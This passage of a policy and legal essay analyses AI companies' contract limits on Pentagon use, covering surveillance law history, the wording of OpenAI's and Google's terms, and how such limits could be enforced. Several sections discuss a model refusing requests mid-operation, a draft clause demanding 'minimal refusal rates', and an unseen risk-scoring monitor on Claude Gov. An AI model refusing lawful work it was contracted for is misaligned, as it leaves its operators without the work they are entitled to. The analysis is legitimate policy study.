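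The third is awkward for Michael because it means the legal system relies partly on companies to resist the government. One company resisted and lost in 2008. An AI developer has no similar right to go to court when the Pentagon runs a model on data the Pentagon already holds, because the developer receives no order to challenge.

The ACLU's later lawsuit over phone records succeeded because of a leak. In June 2013, just over three months after the Supreme Court's decision, The Guardian published an order requiring Verizon to hand over its call records. The ACLU was a Verizon customer, so it could prove that the government had collected its records. AI analysis of purchased data would be harder to expose this way because there would be no court order to leak.

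### Reform in the open

The reforms that followed support the view that public law can correct itself, and they did more than a contract with a single phone company could have. Section 215 was due to expire on 1 June 2015, which forced Congress to vote. The USA Freedom Act became law on 2 June and ended the bulk collection of phone records from late November. It also required the government to release significant opinions of the surveillance court and created a panel of outside lawyers to advise the judges.

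The statute mattered because the privacy board's advice had not ended the program. A year after the board recommended ending it, the board's own progress report still listed that step as not implemented, according to EFF, a digital rights group. In January 2025 Trump removed the board's three Democratic members, which left it without the quorum it needs for most of its work.

Congress responded differently to Bush's wiretapping. In 2008 it passed Section 702, which, according to the inspectors general, gave the government "even broader authority" to intercept international communications than it had under the part of the program Bush had acknowledged. Whether or not people like that outcome, Congress chose it openly, which is how Michael says such decisions should be made.

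The law eventually constrained both programs. For phone records, this took 14 years, the length of seven consecutive two-year AI contracts, and it might have taken longer without leaks to the press. The claim that officials follow the law, and that someone stops them when they don't, is fairly reliable for public programs but much less so for secret ones.

### The F-35 comparison

Better oversight would not settle who should set the limits. Rozenshtein points out that nobody would want Lockheed Martin to sell the military an F-35 fighter and then tell the Pentagon which missions it could fly. Michael drew the same comparison in an interview that a former officer transcribed in *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War*, a post on his blog, CDR Salamander (2026). *Frontier AI, Anthropic, and the Limits of Vendor Power in War*, from the partisan newsletter Amuse on X, describes a hypothetical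 tank that won't start because its maker considers the war illegal.

As the tank comparison suggests, a supplier should not get to reconsider a decision to go to war. But the maker of the imaginary tank controls a lock on it, whereas Anthropic was asking the buyer for a promise.

Governments also accept conditions on fighter jets. Countries that buy F-35s from the United States agree to use them only for certain purposes, such as legitimate self-defense, and not to pass them on without permission. Michael could reply that those conditions come from another elected government, not from Lockheed. That difference matters, but the example shows that a military can rely on equipment with restrictions on its use.

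The argument that law lags behind technology is also weaker for a fighter jet than for a general-purpose model, because a jet does only a few things, which the laws of war have covered for decades.

Some limits are closer to a manufacturer's safety instructions. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told DefenseScoop that she hoped Anthropic was asking what the military wanted to do and how to help it do that safely. She saw nothing wrong with asking such questions about a technology that fails unpredictably. Anthropic's argument that its models were too unreliable for autonomous weapons was partly safety advice. Its objection to surveillance was different, because it would apply even if Claude never made a mistake.

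### The democratic objection

David Gantt, a Harvard law student who agrees with both red lines, gives the fullest version of the democratic argument in *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law* (2026). He condemns the government's retaliation but argues that a company was the wrong body to draw the lines, and he calls this "reverse regulation". Nobody elected Anthropic's leaders, the public can't remove them, and their values may not match the public's.

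Gantt finds this more troubling than ordinary lobbying. An oil company that lobbies for fracking pursues its own interest, and Congress still makes the decision. Anthropic claims to act for everyone, so in his view it takes over the democratic process more completely than a lobbyist does.

Gantt also thinks contract limits are fragile, since a new chief executive or board could quietly weaken them. Anthropic has already weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary commitments on dangerous models. He expected public shareholders to add to the pressure to weaken such limits. That now seems less likely, because Anthropic's plan for going public gives them almost no control, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (October 2026). But under the same plan, seven co-founders and a trust hold most of the power,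 which strengthens his point about accountability.

His most original argument is that if the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's terms, the limits would have taken effect quietly. Voters would not have learned that the administration was unwilling to write such limits itself, and Congress would have felt less pressure to act. There is some evidence for this, since Anthropic's restrictions applied to the military throughout 2025 without much public debate, and senators introduced a group of bills within months of the open break between the Pentagon and the company.

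But the break happened only because Anthropic refused to give up its last two limits. If it had agreed to any lawful use in 2025, voters would have learned even less. Gantt's argument is a good reason to publish the limits in government AI contracts, but not to leave them out.

The history Gantt cites is also less reassuring than he suggests. He argues that lasting protection comes from exposure, public outrage and then legislation, and his examples are FISA in 1978 and its 2008 amendment. FISA fits this pattern well, but the 2008 amendment, while adding some protections, also legalized much of what had caused the outrage.

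### When Congress has said nothing

Congress has passed few rules on purchased data or autonomous weapons, which weakens Michael's objection to rules "above and beyond what Congress has passed." In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, the Center for American Progress is still asking for limits in the fiscal 2027 defense bill.

*Youngstown*, the case Yoo left out, helps explain why Congress's silence matters. Justice Robert Jackson wrote there that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized an action, weakest when Congress has forbidden it, and uncertain when Congress has said nothing. By similar reasoning, a company whose red line blocked a use that Congress had expressly authorized would be obstructing a democratic decision. When Congress has said nothing, neither the company nor the Pentagon can claim to be carrying out Congress's wishes.

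Michael reasonably replies that somebody must decide in the meantime, and that voters chose the president but not Amodei. This argument works well for policies that voters can see, but less well for a classified use of AI, which voters cannot judge because they don't know about it.

A contract limit also needs the consent of an official who answers to the president. Michael told Pirate Wires that the Biden officials who signed the first Anthropic deals were "asleep at the wheel". They may well have been careless, but they served an elected government, and the next administration was free to ask for different terms.

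### The freedom to refuse

Nearly everyone in the dispute agrees that a company may decline to sell to the military. Rozenshtein writes that neither side gets to conscript the other, and even Amuse on X calls abstaining honorable. If a company may refuse every use, it is hard to see why it may not refuse only two. A government that dislikes the offer can buy from someone else.

This argument weakens if the buyer comes to depend on the product, or if every leading company sets the same limits. In the second case, a few boards of directors would in effect be making national policy. That did not happen in 2026, because OpenAI and xAI were willing to accept the Pentagon's terms.

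The same competition limits what a company can achieve by refusing. In 2006, a lawyer for Qwest's former chief executive said the phone company had declined to give the NSA its call records without legal process. Other companies cooperated, so Qwest's refusal protected its own customers but did not stop the program.

Companies must also be able to refuse the government's terms without being punished, or officials cannot defend those terms by saying that nobody has to sell. But Michael has vowed to use export controls and other executive tools to check AI companies that do not cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*.

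### A future president and a hostile vendor

Rozenshtein tests the principle on a case with different politics. He imagines that in 2029 a president's government relies on xAI, and the company refuses to let its models support asylum processing or civil rights enforcement. Like Anthropic, xAI would be declining to help with lawful government work that it had decided was wrong, but people who cheered Anthropic might find xAI's refusal outrageous.

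Rozenshtein concludes that the president should be able to drop xAI. That seems right, and it is a strong argument against letting any vendor become irreplaceable. But it does not show that the government should never accept a vendor's restrictions, because the company in his example loses the government as a customer without having to change its policy.

Anyone who accepts an any-lawful-use clause because they trust this administration is also trusting the next one. If Hegseth signs a contract with such a clause, his successor inherits it and can rewrite the Pentagon's directives, and the next attorney general can reinterpret the law.

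### Tools that might stop working

Michael's most practical argument is about the Pentagon's dependence on Claude. Ma (2026) reports in *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* that he became alarmed after Anthropic asked Palantir about the Maduro raid, a question the company called routine. Michael wondered what would happen if the software refused a request in the next operation and left troops at risk. The Pentagon had no substitute because Claude was then the only frontier model on classified networks.

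The concern is reasonable even if Anthropic had no such intention. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) describes several ways a supplier can influence military decisions without meaning any harm. It can train a model to refuse certain requests, change the model's behavior in an update, or gain bargaining power because it could withdraw access. An any-lawful-use clause does not remove these risks by itself, because permitting a request does not ensure that the model will carry it out.

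Wei and Shu recommend making models replaceable. The government would own the software that assigns tasks, applies limits and keeps records, so it could swap one company's model for another. Michael also wants several suppliers, all on the same terms, saying "I need redundancy". But with redundancy, one supplier's red line would matter much less, so the Pentagon would have less reason to demand unrestricted terms from all of them.

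The Pentagon may not have reached that point. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) reports that it was still unclear in October whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement for Claude.

### Limits known in advance

The need for predictable tools counts most heavily against a supplier that wants to approve uses one at a time. Michael says Anthropic proposed something like this. He says that when he raised his example of the 90-second missile, he was told an exception might be possible but "just call me". If this account is right, the proposal was absurd. Anthropic has called the account "patently false", while Michael says 20 people in the room could confirm it.

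Commanders can, however, plan around a limit that both sides agree on beforehand. The former officer who blogs as CDR Salamander compares Anthropic's terms to the "national caveats" he dealt with at NATO's headquarters in Kabul. Allied governments restricted what their troops could do, so a district might have 2,500 soldiers of whom only 100 could go on combat missions. He hated these rules, but he knew about them in advance, and NATO fought under them for years.

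His example also shows that the breadth of a restriction matters. Michael told Pirate Wires that the original terms were 25 pages long and banned even planning strikes. Breaking Defense reported that Anthropic's general usage policy also prohibited tracking people for "battlefield management applications". The military could hardly accept such terms for a tool it meant to use in war. But by February, Anthropic had dropped every restriction except its two red lines.

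Michael thought even a short list was risky because he could not foresee every exception a department of three million people might need. This objection is weak when applied to the limit on surveillance. He told Pirate Wires that spying on Americans is "not our business", and if that is true, the military should rarely need an urgent exception. The main risk is that a badly worded ban would also block foreign intelligence work.

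His objection is much stronger for autonomous weapons, which the Pentagon openly wants. Michael's example was Golden Dome, a planned missile shield with some of its weapons in orbit. It would have to tell warheads from decoys and fire too fast for a person to approve each shot. A ban with no exception for missile defense could block it. By Michael's own account, though, Anthropic granted an exception for drone swarms and was open to one for missile defense, so the two sides might have agreed on a narrower ban.

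An any-lawful-use clause also leaves some uncertainty. Courts and Congress can change the law during a contract, and a military lawyer can advise against a strike at the last minute. Commanders accept the risk of late legal advice because the lawyer works within their own chain of command and can usually answer in time.

Even a short, narrow red line could cause the interruption Michael fears if it were vaguely worded and the company could suspend access whenever it suspected a breach. Requiring the company to keep the model running and take its complaint to court afterward would largely remove that danger.

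## How contract restrictions are worded

A red line must be worded well to be useful to the people it protects and to the commanders who must plan around it. Government AI contracts use three main forms of wording, which a simple hall rental can illustrate. A town's lease could allow any lawful event. It could add that the tenant must obey the fire code, which already applies. Or it could ban fireworks, even if the fire code allows them.

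Allowing any lawful event is like the any-lawful-use clause. Requiring events to follow the fire code is like a restriction by reference, which forbids only what named laws or policies already forbid. Banning fireworks is like a self-standing prohibition, which forbids a described use whether or not the law allows it. The comparison makes the restriction by reference look stronger than it is, because the Pentagon can revise some of the policies it cites, including Directive 3000.09 and, with the attorney general, the manual on intelligence collection.

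A restriction that cites existing law still has some effect, because if the Pentagon breaks that law, it also breaks the contract, which gives the company its own grounds for complaint. But Tillipman argues that the form of a restriction determines who interprets it. Anthropic reportedly wanted explicit prohibitions that it could enforce itself. OpenAI tied its limits to laws and policies that the Pentagon interprets first, and often alone.

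Small qualifiers can undo either kind of limit. In the talks with Anthropic, the Pentagon offered to promise human oversight and to keep the ability to override or disable the AI system "as appropriate". The newsletter writer thezvi points out in *A Tale of Three Contracts* (2026) that this promise would mean nothing if officials decided an override was not appropriate, which they might do if, for instance, an enemy could exploit it. By this account, the Pentagon was eventually willing to drop most uses of the phrase, but not to give up bulk analysis of Americans' data.

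### OpenAI's February terms

On 28 February, OpenAI published a few paragraphs of its agreement with the Pentagon. They let the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes", provided the use also fits applicable law, the Pentagon's operational requirements, and "well-established" safety and oversight protocols. In the closest reading of these terms, *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, Howard and Versweyveld (2026) think the conditions barely narrow the permission. "Applicable law" repeats "lawful", the Pentagon decides what its operations require, and the military could probably write the protocols itself, since none are well established for this technology.

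OpenAI's term on weapons prohibits using the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons", but only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy "requires human control". No federal statute appears to require it, and the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which is a looser standard. The term may therefore forbid nothing that the directive allows, and the prohibition would shrink if the Pentagon loosened its policy.

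OpenAI worded its limit on other high-stakes decisions the same way. The model may not take over a decision that the same authorities require a person to approve. OpenAI gives social credit scoring as an example of what its third red line excludes, but this term would block such scoring only if an existing rule required a person to approve the decision.

The next sentence cites the directive by its date, 25 January 2023, and states that AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems must undergo rigorous testing. Howard and Versweyveld think this describes Pentagon policy but doesn't promise to follow it. That is debatable, since the sentence uses the word "must" and contract terms are usually meant to do more than inform. Even as a promise, it would require testing and allow any autonomous weapon that passed.

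**"Unconstrained"**

For intelligence work, the agreement requires "any handling of private information" to comply with the Fourth Amendment, several surveillance statutes, Executive Order 12333 and Pentagon directives. It also forbids "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information "as consistent with these authorities".

Almost any program has some constraint. Even a search of 50 million people's records for a single year is limited by the number of people and the period. According to TechYes, an OpenAI spokesperson read the term much more strictly, as ruling out bulk, open-ended or generalized analysis of Americans' data. That would be a real limit, and OpenAI could have put those words in the contract.

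The legal authorities the contract cites don't supply the missing limit. Laperruque notes in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* (2026) that Executive Order 12333 was the basis for programs such as CO-TRAVELER and Dishfire, which gathered data on millions of people. The word "private" creates another gap, because intelligence rules class data from brokers as publicly available. A Pentagon lawyer could therefore argue that purchased records are not private information.

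A final sentence bars use for domestic law enforcement "except as permitted by the Posse Comitatus Act and other applicable law", which the Pentagon already had to obey.

Several readers concluded that the February terms added little to the law. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, said the only real restriction beyond obeying the law was that the Pentagon must follow its own policy, which it can change whenever it likes. Howard and Versweyveld report that Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee, called the text "all lawful use" followed by window dressing.

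OpenAI says that existing law, the contract, its cloud-only deployment, its safety stack and its own security-cleared staff together make mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons impossible. It also says that the Pentagon considers mass domestic surveillance illegal and that the contract explicitly excludes it from lawful use.

That defense relies on a doubtful view of the law. A user on X asked Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national security partnerships, whether the Pentagon could analyze commercially available data at scale. She replied that it "has no legal authority to do this", according to The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026). The 2022 report for the Director of National Intelligence describes defense agencies buying such data. If OpenAI's negotiators shared Mulligan's view, they may have left purchased data out of the February terms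 because they thought the law already covered it.

### What the March amendment adds

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon went back to the Pentagon for stronger wording, and the company announced two new sentences on 2 March. The next day, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the two sides had agreed on the language but had not signed it.

The first sentence states that, "consistent with applicable laws", the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. The second states that the Pentagon "understands" this to prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including through the "procurement or use" of commercially acquired personal data.

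The new sentences are a clear improvement. They drop "mass" and "unconstrained", so in principle they cover surveillance of even one person, and they mention purchased data. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army and generally a critic of the deal, said a limit on using commercial datasets for intelligence would go beyond current law if the Pentagon applied it in good faith. He co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds. Bullock also thought the surveillance language was significantly better, but noted that the amendment did nothing about autonomous weapons.

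The phrase "consistent with applicable laws" could simply emphasize that surveillance would be illegal as well as a breach of contract, or it could limit the prohibition to surveillance that the law forbids. Tillipman leans toward the second reading because the rest of the published agreement ties its limits to the law.

An ordinary spy case also supports that reading. Suppose the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court lets the government wiretap an American suspected of spying for Russia. If the prohibition had no exception for lawful surveillance, the Pentagon could not use the model to examine the intercepted messages. The Pentagon is unlikely to have agreed to that. So the phrase probably allows some lawful surveillance, but the published text does not specify how much.

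In comments that thezvi collected, Carson imagined how an "evil General Counsel" at the Pentagon would get around the amendment's terms "surveillance", "tracking" and "monitoring". This lawyer would argue that surveillance under FISA means intercepting communications, so analyzing purchased location data does not count. The lawyer would also argue that tracking and monitoring imply following someone over time, so neither term covers a single request to list everyone who went to a mosque in Tulsa and booked a trip to New York.

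Carson's argument about surveillance has a weak point, because FISA defines the narrower term "electronic surveillance", while the amendment expressly includes the use of purchased data. If surveillance, tracking and monitoring could never involve purchased data, that provision would be pointless, and courts usually avoid reading contracts that way. His argument about single requests is harder to answer, because the published text doesn't define tracking or monitoring. Laperruque adds that the government has long maintained surveillance means collecting data, not searching it afterward.

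Carson's hypothetical lawyer would also welcome the phrase "the Department understands", which is weaker than a plain statement that the limit prohibits these things. It is not clear why the parties avoided the stronger wording.

The word **"intentionally"** may cause the most trouble, because agencies describe much of their data on Americans as incidental. Laperruque gives the example of US Special Operations Command, which bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If 1% of those users were Americans, the military obtained the movements of nearly a million Americans, arguably without deliberately tracking anyone.

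Similar wording has misled the public before. In March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered "No, sir" and then "Not wittingly", according to The Intercept. At the time, the agency was collecting phone records in bulk under Section 215.

A lawyer Howard consulted was surprised that the amendment did not also cover recklessness or negligence. The wording probably doesn't cover an analyst whose badly designed search collects data on thousands of Americans. It also might not cover cases where a model gathers more about Americans than its user asked for, which was one of the worries Anthropic raised.

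The Pentagon has a legitimate reason to want the word, though. Without it, a single American's name in a file about a foreign army might put the government in breach. Tillipman suggests two ways to avoid this without excusing too much. The contract could define domestic surveillance to include foreseeable incidental results, or it could require special handling whenever such results appear.

### The promise about intelligence agencies

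OpenAI also announced that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use its services. This exclusion could matter more than any definition, because those agencies buy much of the data in question and hold the results of FISA surveillance.

But the two sentences OpenAI quoted from the contract do not contain this promise. OpenAI wrote that the Pentagon had "affirmed" it. Carson doubted that the promise was in the contract at all, because it would keep OpenAI's models out of urgent intelligence work on the war with Iran.

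The promise may also be easy to undo. OpenAI announced that serving these agencies would require "a new agreement", while Altman wrote of a "follow-on modification" to the existing one. Either way, OpenAI would have to consent. But Mulligan has already said she would want to work with the NSA "if the right safeguards were in place". Laperruque asks what happens in a joint task force that includes intelligence staff, or when an intelligence agency asks another part of the Pentagon to run a search for it.

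Rozenshtein told The Intercept that OpenAI could clear up these doubts only by releasing the contract. He thought OpenAI might either know that its red lines have no force and want favorable publicity, or understand the contract differently from the Pentagon.

### "Minimal refusal rates"

More contract documents became public in September, when The Intercept obtained over 400 pages of them through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. They cover the July 2025 awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and later amendments. Many are heavily redacted, and only one, OpenAI's, reflects a deployment on classified networks (Biddle, 2026, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*).

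The released text of P00003, an amendment to OpenAI's award, calls for a version of the company's technology with "minimal refusal rates". A separate document shows that OpenAI and the Pentagon agreed to an expanded P00003 on 6 February, three weeks before OpenAI announced its red lines. OpenAI says the released text was an early Pentagon draft and that it rejected the refusal language, which does not appear in the signed version.

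*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that a Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Pentagon needed more time to look into it. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents were labeled as drafts. OpenAI's explanation may still be correct, since agencies sometimes release the wrong file.

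Whoever is right, a few published paragraphs are not enough to establish what a contract permits. One clause could keep a company's red line while another requires the company to supply a model that hardly ever refuses. The red line would still formally bind the Pentagon, but the company would have given up much of its ability to block a forbidden request.

### What other companies accepted

Google confirmed its own classified agreement on 28 April, a day after more than 580 of its employees urged it to refuse such a deal. The contract permits "any lawful government purpose", according to The Next Web. Google proposed extra language on surveillance and weapons during the negotiations, The Information reported, and the final text includes some.

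In that text, the parties agree that the system is not meant for mass surveillance at home or for autonomous weapons, and that it "should not" serve either purpose. The phrase "without appropriate human oversight and control" follows the mention of weapons. This wording is weaker than a self-standing prohibition in two ways, although it resembles one because it cites no law. First, contracts normally use "shall not" or "will not" to forbid something, while "should not" can be just advice. Second, the phrase about human oversight could apply to surveillance as well as weapons, in which case the text would allow mass surveillance with appropriate oversight and control.

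Google's wording goes further than OpenAI's in one respect. It includes "target selection" as part of autonomous weapons, so it might cover a model that proposes targets for a person to approve. But that person's approval might count as "appropriate human oversight", which would make the use acceptable.

The deal also gives Google no right to "control or veto" lawful operational decisions and requires it to help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks, according to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reported that Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, called the limits "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". Google says it remains committed to the view that nobody should use AI for these purposes without appropriate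 human oversight.

On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements for classified work with SpaceX (which owns xAI), OpenAI, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, as well as Google, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026). Little is public about the terms. One of the companies said its agreement required human oversight in certain cases, according to Emirates 24|7's *Pentagon inks AI deals with Google, Microsoft, AWS, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX*. In March Sam Altman, whose company OpenAI competes with xAI, predicted to his staff that xAI would effectively tell the Pentagon "We'll do whatever you want".

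### Can a contract fix the law at its signing date?

A restriction that refers to a law or policy loses its value if the government can loosen that law or policy. OpenAI says its contract prevents this by citing surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so the Pentagon must keep to those standards even if the rules change. Mulligan said OpenAI intended "applicable law" to mean the law at the time of signing. OpenAI's claim became more important in June, when President Trump ordered the Pentagon to revise Directive 3000.09.

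Howard and Versweyveld argue that the published words don't tie the contract to the law of a particular date, because permission to do anything "lawful" normally changes with the law. They cite more than a century of cases in support.

In 1871, a railroad gave a couple free lifetime passes to settle their claim over an accident. Congress prohibited free passes in 1906, and the railroad stopped honoring theirs. In *Louisville & Nashville Railroad v. Mottley* (1911), the Supreme Court ruled for the railroad because the promise, though valid when made, became unenforceable once the new statute prohibited it.

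*United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996) arose from the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s. Federal regulators had persuaded healthy savings banks to take over failing ones by promising them favorable accounting rules. Congress abolished those rules in 1989, which ruined some of the merged banks. The banks' contracts required them to comply with all "applicable statutes". Howard and Versweyveld read the case as showing that such a phrase means the law in force at any given time, and that OpenAI's "applicable law" should therefore mean the same.

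Howard and Versweyveld also rely on the sovereign acts doctrine. Under this doctrine, when the government takes a public and general action, such as passing a law that affects everyone, it does not owe its contractors compensation for the effects on them. A federal appeals court said in 2008 that this principle was "inherent in every government contract". Howard and Versweyveld therefore doubt that the US government would be bound even by an explicit "freezing clause", which promises that only the laws in force at signing will apply. Such clauses appear mainly in international investment agreements between countries and foreign investors, and the experts they asked had never seen one in American government procurement.

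They are probably right about OpenAI's published text. A court would ask what both sides understood the words to mean, so OpenAI's private intention counts only if the Pentagon shared it or had reason to know of it. The parties dated their reference to Directive 3000.09 but not their references to "applicable law" or "applicable DoD directives", which suggests they knew how to tie the contract to the rules as they stood on a particular date and did so at most once. The dated sentence is also about testing, so holding the parties to that version of the directive would not preserve any requirement of human control.

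The debate often confuses whether a contract can stop the law from changing with whether the Pentagon can promise to keep to an older, stricter standard after the law loosens. Congress can change the law regardless of what the Pentagon has signed, but that does not rule out such a promise.

*Mottley* doesn't rule out such a promise. The railroad could not honor the passes without breaking the law, whereas the Pentagon can still lawfully carry out tests after dropping the testing rule from its directive. An agency that honors the old promise just does less than the law allows, as it does whenever it complies with a software license limited to 500 computers. The Mottleys' problem would arise only if Congress forbade the Pentagon to honor such limits, for example by imposing any-lawful-use terms on existing contracts.

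*Winstar* supports OpenAI's general idea more than Howard and Versweyveld suggest. Seven justices held that the government owed the savings banks damages for breaking its promise, even though Congress was free to change the rules. Justice David Souter explained in the lead opinion that a promise to bear the risk of a change in the law "does not strip the Government of its legislative sovereignty".

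Souter also rejected the sovereign acts defense, partly because Congress had aimed the 1989 law largely at the government's own contracts. If the Pentagon rewrote its weapons directive to escape an AI contract, it would face a similar objection. An internal directive on weapons probably does not even count as a public and general act.

The promise would have to be explicit. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote in *Winstar* that governments "do not ordinarily agree to curtail their sovereign or legislative powers", and that courts should read contracts with this in mind. A clear clause might state that the Pentagon will not use the model in any way the 2023 directive forbade, even if it later amends, replaces or waives that directive. OpenAI has published nothing that explicit. Even if a company sued over such a clause and won, it might receive only money, which would not undo the Pentagon's use of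 the model.

Tying a contract to the law as it stood at signing can also work against the company. OpenAI announced its terms four months before the Supreme Court decided *Chatrie*, which strengthened privacy rights in location data, and before Section 702 lapsed. Mulligan reads the contract as preserving the looser surveillance law of early 2026. If that is right, the Pentagon must still obey current law, but OpenAI could not treat a violation of the newer rules as a breach of contract. A company that wants protection whether the law loosens or tightens should ask the Pentagon to follow the law at signing or the current law, whichever is stricter.

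### Defining mass surveillance

A standalone prohibition avoids the problem of the law changing, but the parties then have to describe the forbidden conduct themselves. Wittes thought Anthropic had not done this well. "Mass surveillance" is a phrase activists use, and it doesn't correspond to any category in American law.

Read literally, the phrase covers too much. Cameras outside the Pentagon film everyone who approaches, and software could compare their faces with pictures of known terrorists. Health officials study vaccination records to follow the spread of a disease. A military planner might need data on where Americans live in an area the United States is considering bombing. These all involve information about large numbers of people, but few critics of surveillance would want to stop them.

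The obvious ways to narrow the phrase make it too narrow. Prohibiting only unlawful surveillance would add nothing to an any-lawful-use clause. Wittes also considers barring Claude from helping with communications surveillance unless a statute authorizes it. That would have allowed surveillance under Section 702, which Congress repeatedly approved, but not under Executive Order 12333. He rejects the idea because it ignores everything other than communications, such as satellite images, bank transactions, medical records and a possible DNA database of Americans overseas. Such a clause would also have left the contract's limit unclear when Section 702 lapsed in June after a failed vote in Congress, even though neither party to the contract had chosen to change it.

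Wittes would instead bar the model from helping to covertly gather bulk data on large numbers of Americans for intelligence purposes, unless the government has a warrant or other legal process. The ban would apply to every kind of data, even when gathering it is legal, but not to the analysis of data the government already has. He thinks Anthropic should keep Claude from spying on Americans but not restrict how the government internally handles data it acquired lawfully.

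The secrecy test works well for his own examples. The prohibition would not cover disease tracking or cameras at a base gate, because both are done openly. It would cover secretly buying records of millions of people's movements, even though that involves no communications.

Leaving out analysis is a serious weakness, though, because an agency needs a frontier model to read everything in a database it has bought. Under Wittes's definition, a clerk could buy the data without AI and then give all of it to Claude, which is what Amodei was worried about.

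The exception for legal process is also too broad. The surveillance court approved the bulk collection of phone records under Section 215 for years, so Wittes's wording would have allowed a model to help with it. Public cameras are visible, so it is unclear whether using them to follow a whole population would count as covert.

A definition based on what the model produces would fit the problem better. The contract could forbid using the model to profile, rank or pick out identifiable Americans from data on large numbers of people, unless the government already has specific grounds for looking at each of them. Statistics on disease or on the population near a target would still be allowed because they identify nobody. Cameras at a base gate would need a written exception. This wording would restrict some intelligence work that the law permits, and the Pentagon would have to decide whether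 to accept that.

### One database under each wording

In the earlier example of purchased data, a defense intelligence agency has bought a year of records on 50 million US residents. Using a model to rank those residents by how likely they are to join a protest is probably illegal already, but using it to find people who resemble known foreign agents is mostly legal.

| Contract wording | Does it forbid ranking likely protesters? | Does it forbid the search for foreign agents? |
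|---|---|---|
| Any lawful use | Only as far as the law does | No |
| OpenAI's terms of 28 February | Only as far as the law does | Probably not |
| OpenAI's terms of 2 March | Probably | Disputed |
| OpenAI's exclusion of intelligence agencies, if binding | Yes, for this agency | Yes, for this agency |
| Google's reported terms | Unclear, because of "should not" and "appropriate" | Unclear, for the same reasons |
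| Wittes's definition | The secret purchase, but not the ranking | The secret purchase, but not the search |
| A ban on bulk analysis of Americans' data, as Anthropic sought | Yes | Yes |

The contract's wording matters most in the search for foreign agents, because the law restricts that search so little. Under the March terms, the Pentagon could argue that it was deliberately looking for only a few spies and that its use of everyone else's records was incidental. OpenAI could reply that the Pentagon had deliberately used purchased data, which the amendment explicitly mentions, on all 50 million people. OpenAI's argument is closer to the ordinary meaning of the words, but the Pentagon would run the search under its own interpretation first.

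Anthropic's ban is the clearest, but it blocks a search that many Americans might support. The parties could narrow the ban with an exception for people the agency already has reason to suspect. The agency could then check a named suspect's travel against the database, but it could not use the model to find suspects among everyone else.

OpenAI's exclusion of intelligence agencies depends on who runs the search, although it looks almost as strong in the table. If the agency passed the database to an Army office outside the intelligence system, the exclusion might no longer apply, and whether the contract allowed the search would again depend on what "intentionally" and "surveillance" mean.

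## Enforcing a restriction against a government

Suppose the contract plainly forbids bulk analysis of Americans' data, but the defense agency still has the model search its 50 million purchased files for likely foreign agents. At the prices assumed earlier, the model would read them all for $500,000, perhaps within days. To stop the search, the company would have to learn of it and get someone to act on its objection before the model finished.

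### Would the company find out?

Anthropic probably wouldn't have known about the search. Its limit on Pentagon use was purely contractual, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the company couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts. Claude Gov, Anthropic's model for national security customers, had a monitor that scored prompts for risk, but the court found that Anthropic couldn't see those scores either. The monitor might have given the search a high score without anyone at Anthropic knowing.

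The Pentagon had claimed that Anthropic had too much control over Claude. In the memo that justified the supply chain risk designation, Emil Michael warned that the company could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. The court found no evidence for this. A deployed Claude model stays the same until someone replaces it with a newly trained one, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving. The same findings also mean that Anthropic could not have interrupted a forbidden search even if it had known about one.

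A company that can't see the prompts has to ask other people how the government is using its model. Michael's memo listed the Anthropic executive's question to a software vendor among the reasons Anthropic had become a security risk, so other suppliers may now hesitate to ask.

Software companies often reserve a right to audit their customers, but the government's standard terms make audits a weak way to enforce limits on use. The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates many purchases for federal agencies. Under its terms for commercial products, *552.212-4 Contract Terms and Conditions* (2026), a supplier whose license allows audits pays for them and may bill the agency for any discrepancy. A company that sold 500 licenses and finds 600 in use can bill for the extra 100. A forbidden search, however, has no set price to bill, and an auditor would need access to classified prompts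 to notice it.

### Keep performing, sue later

If the company did find out, its options would depend on how the government bought the model. Tillipman explains in *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (Washington Technology, 2026) that when an agency buys a commercial product under the standard rules, the starting point is the seller's usual terms, including its usage policy. A company can therefore get a restriction into a government contract quite easily, but enforcing it is much harder.

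Unlike an ordinary customer, the government can end a contract for its own convenience and order changes to the work. The Contract Disputes Act of 1978 gives contractors some protection in return, but Tillipman notes that a contractor must typically keep performing during a dispute and seek relief later, usually as money.

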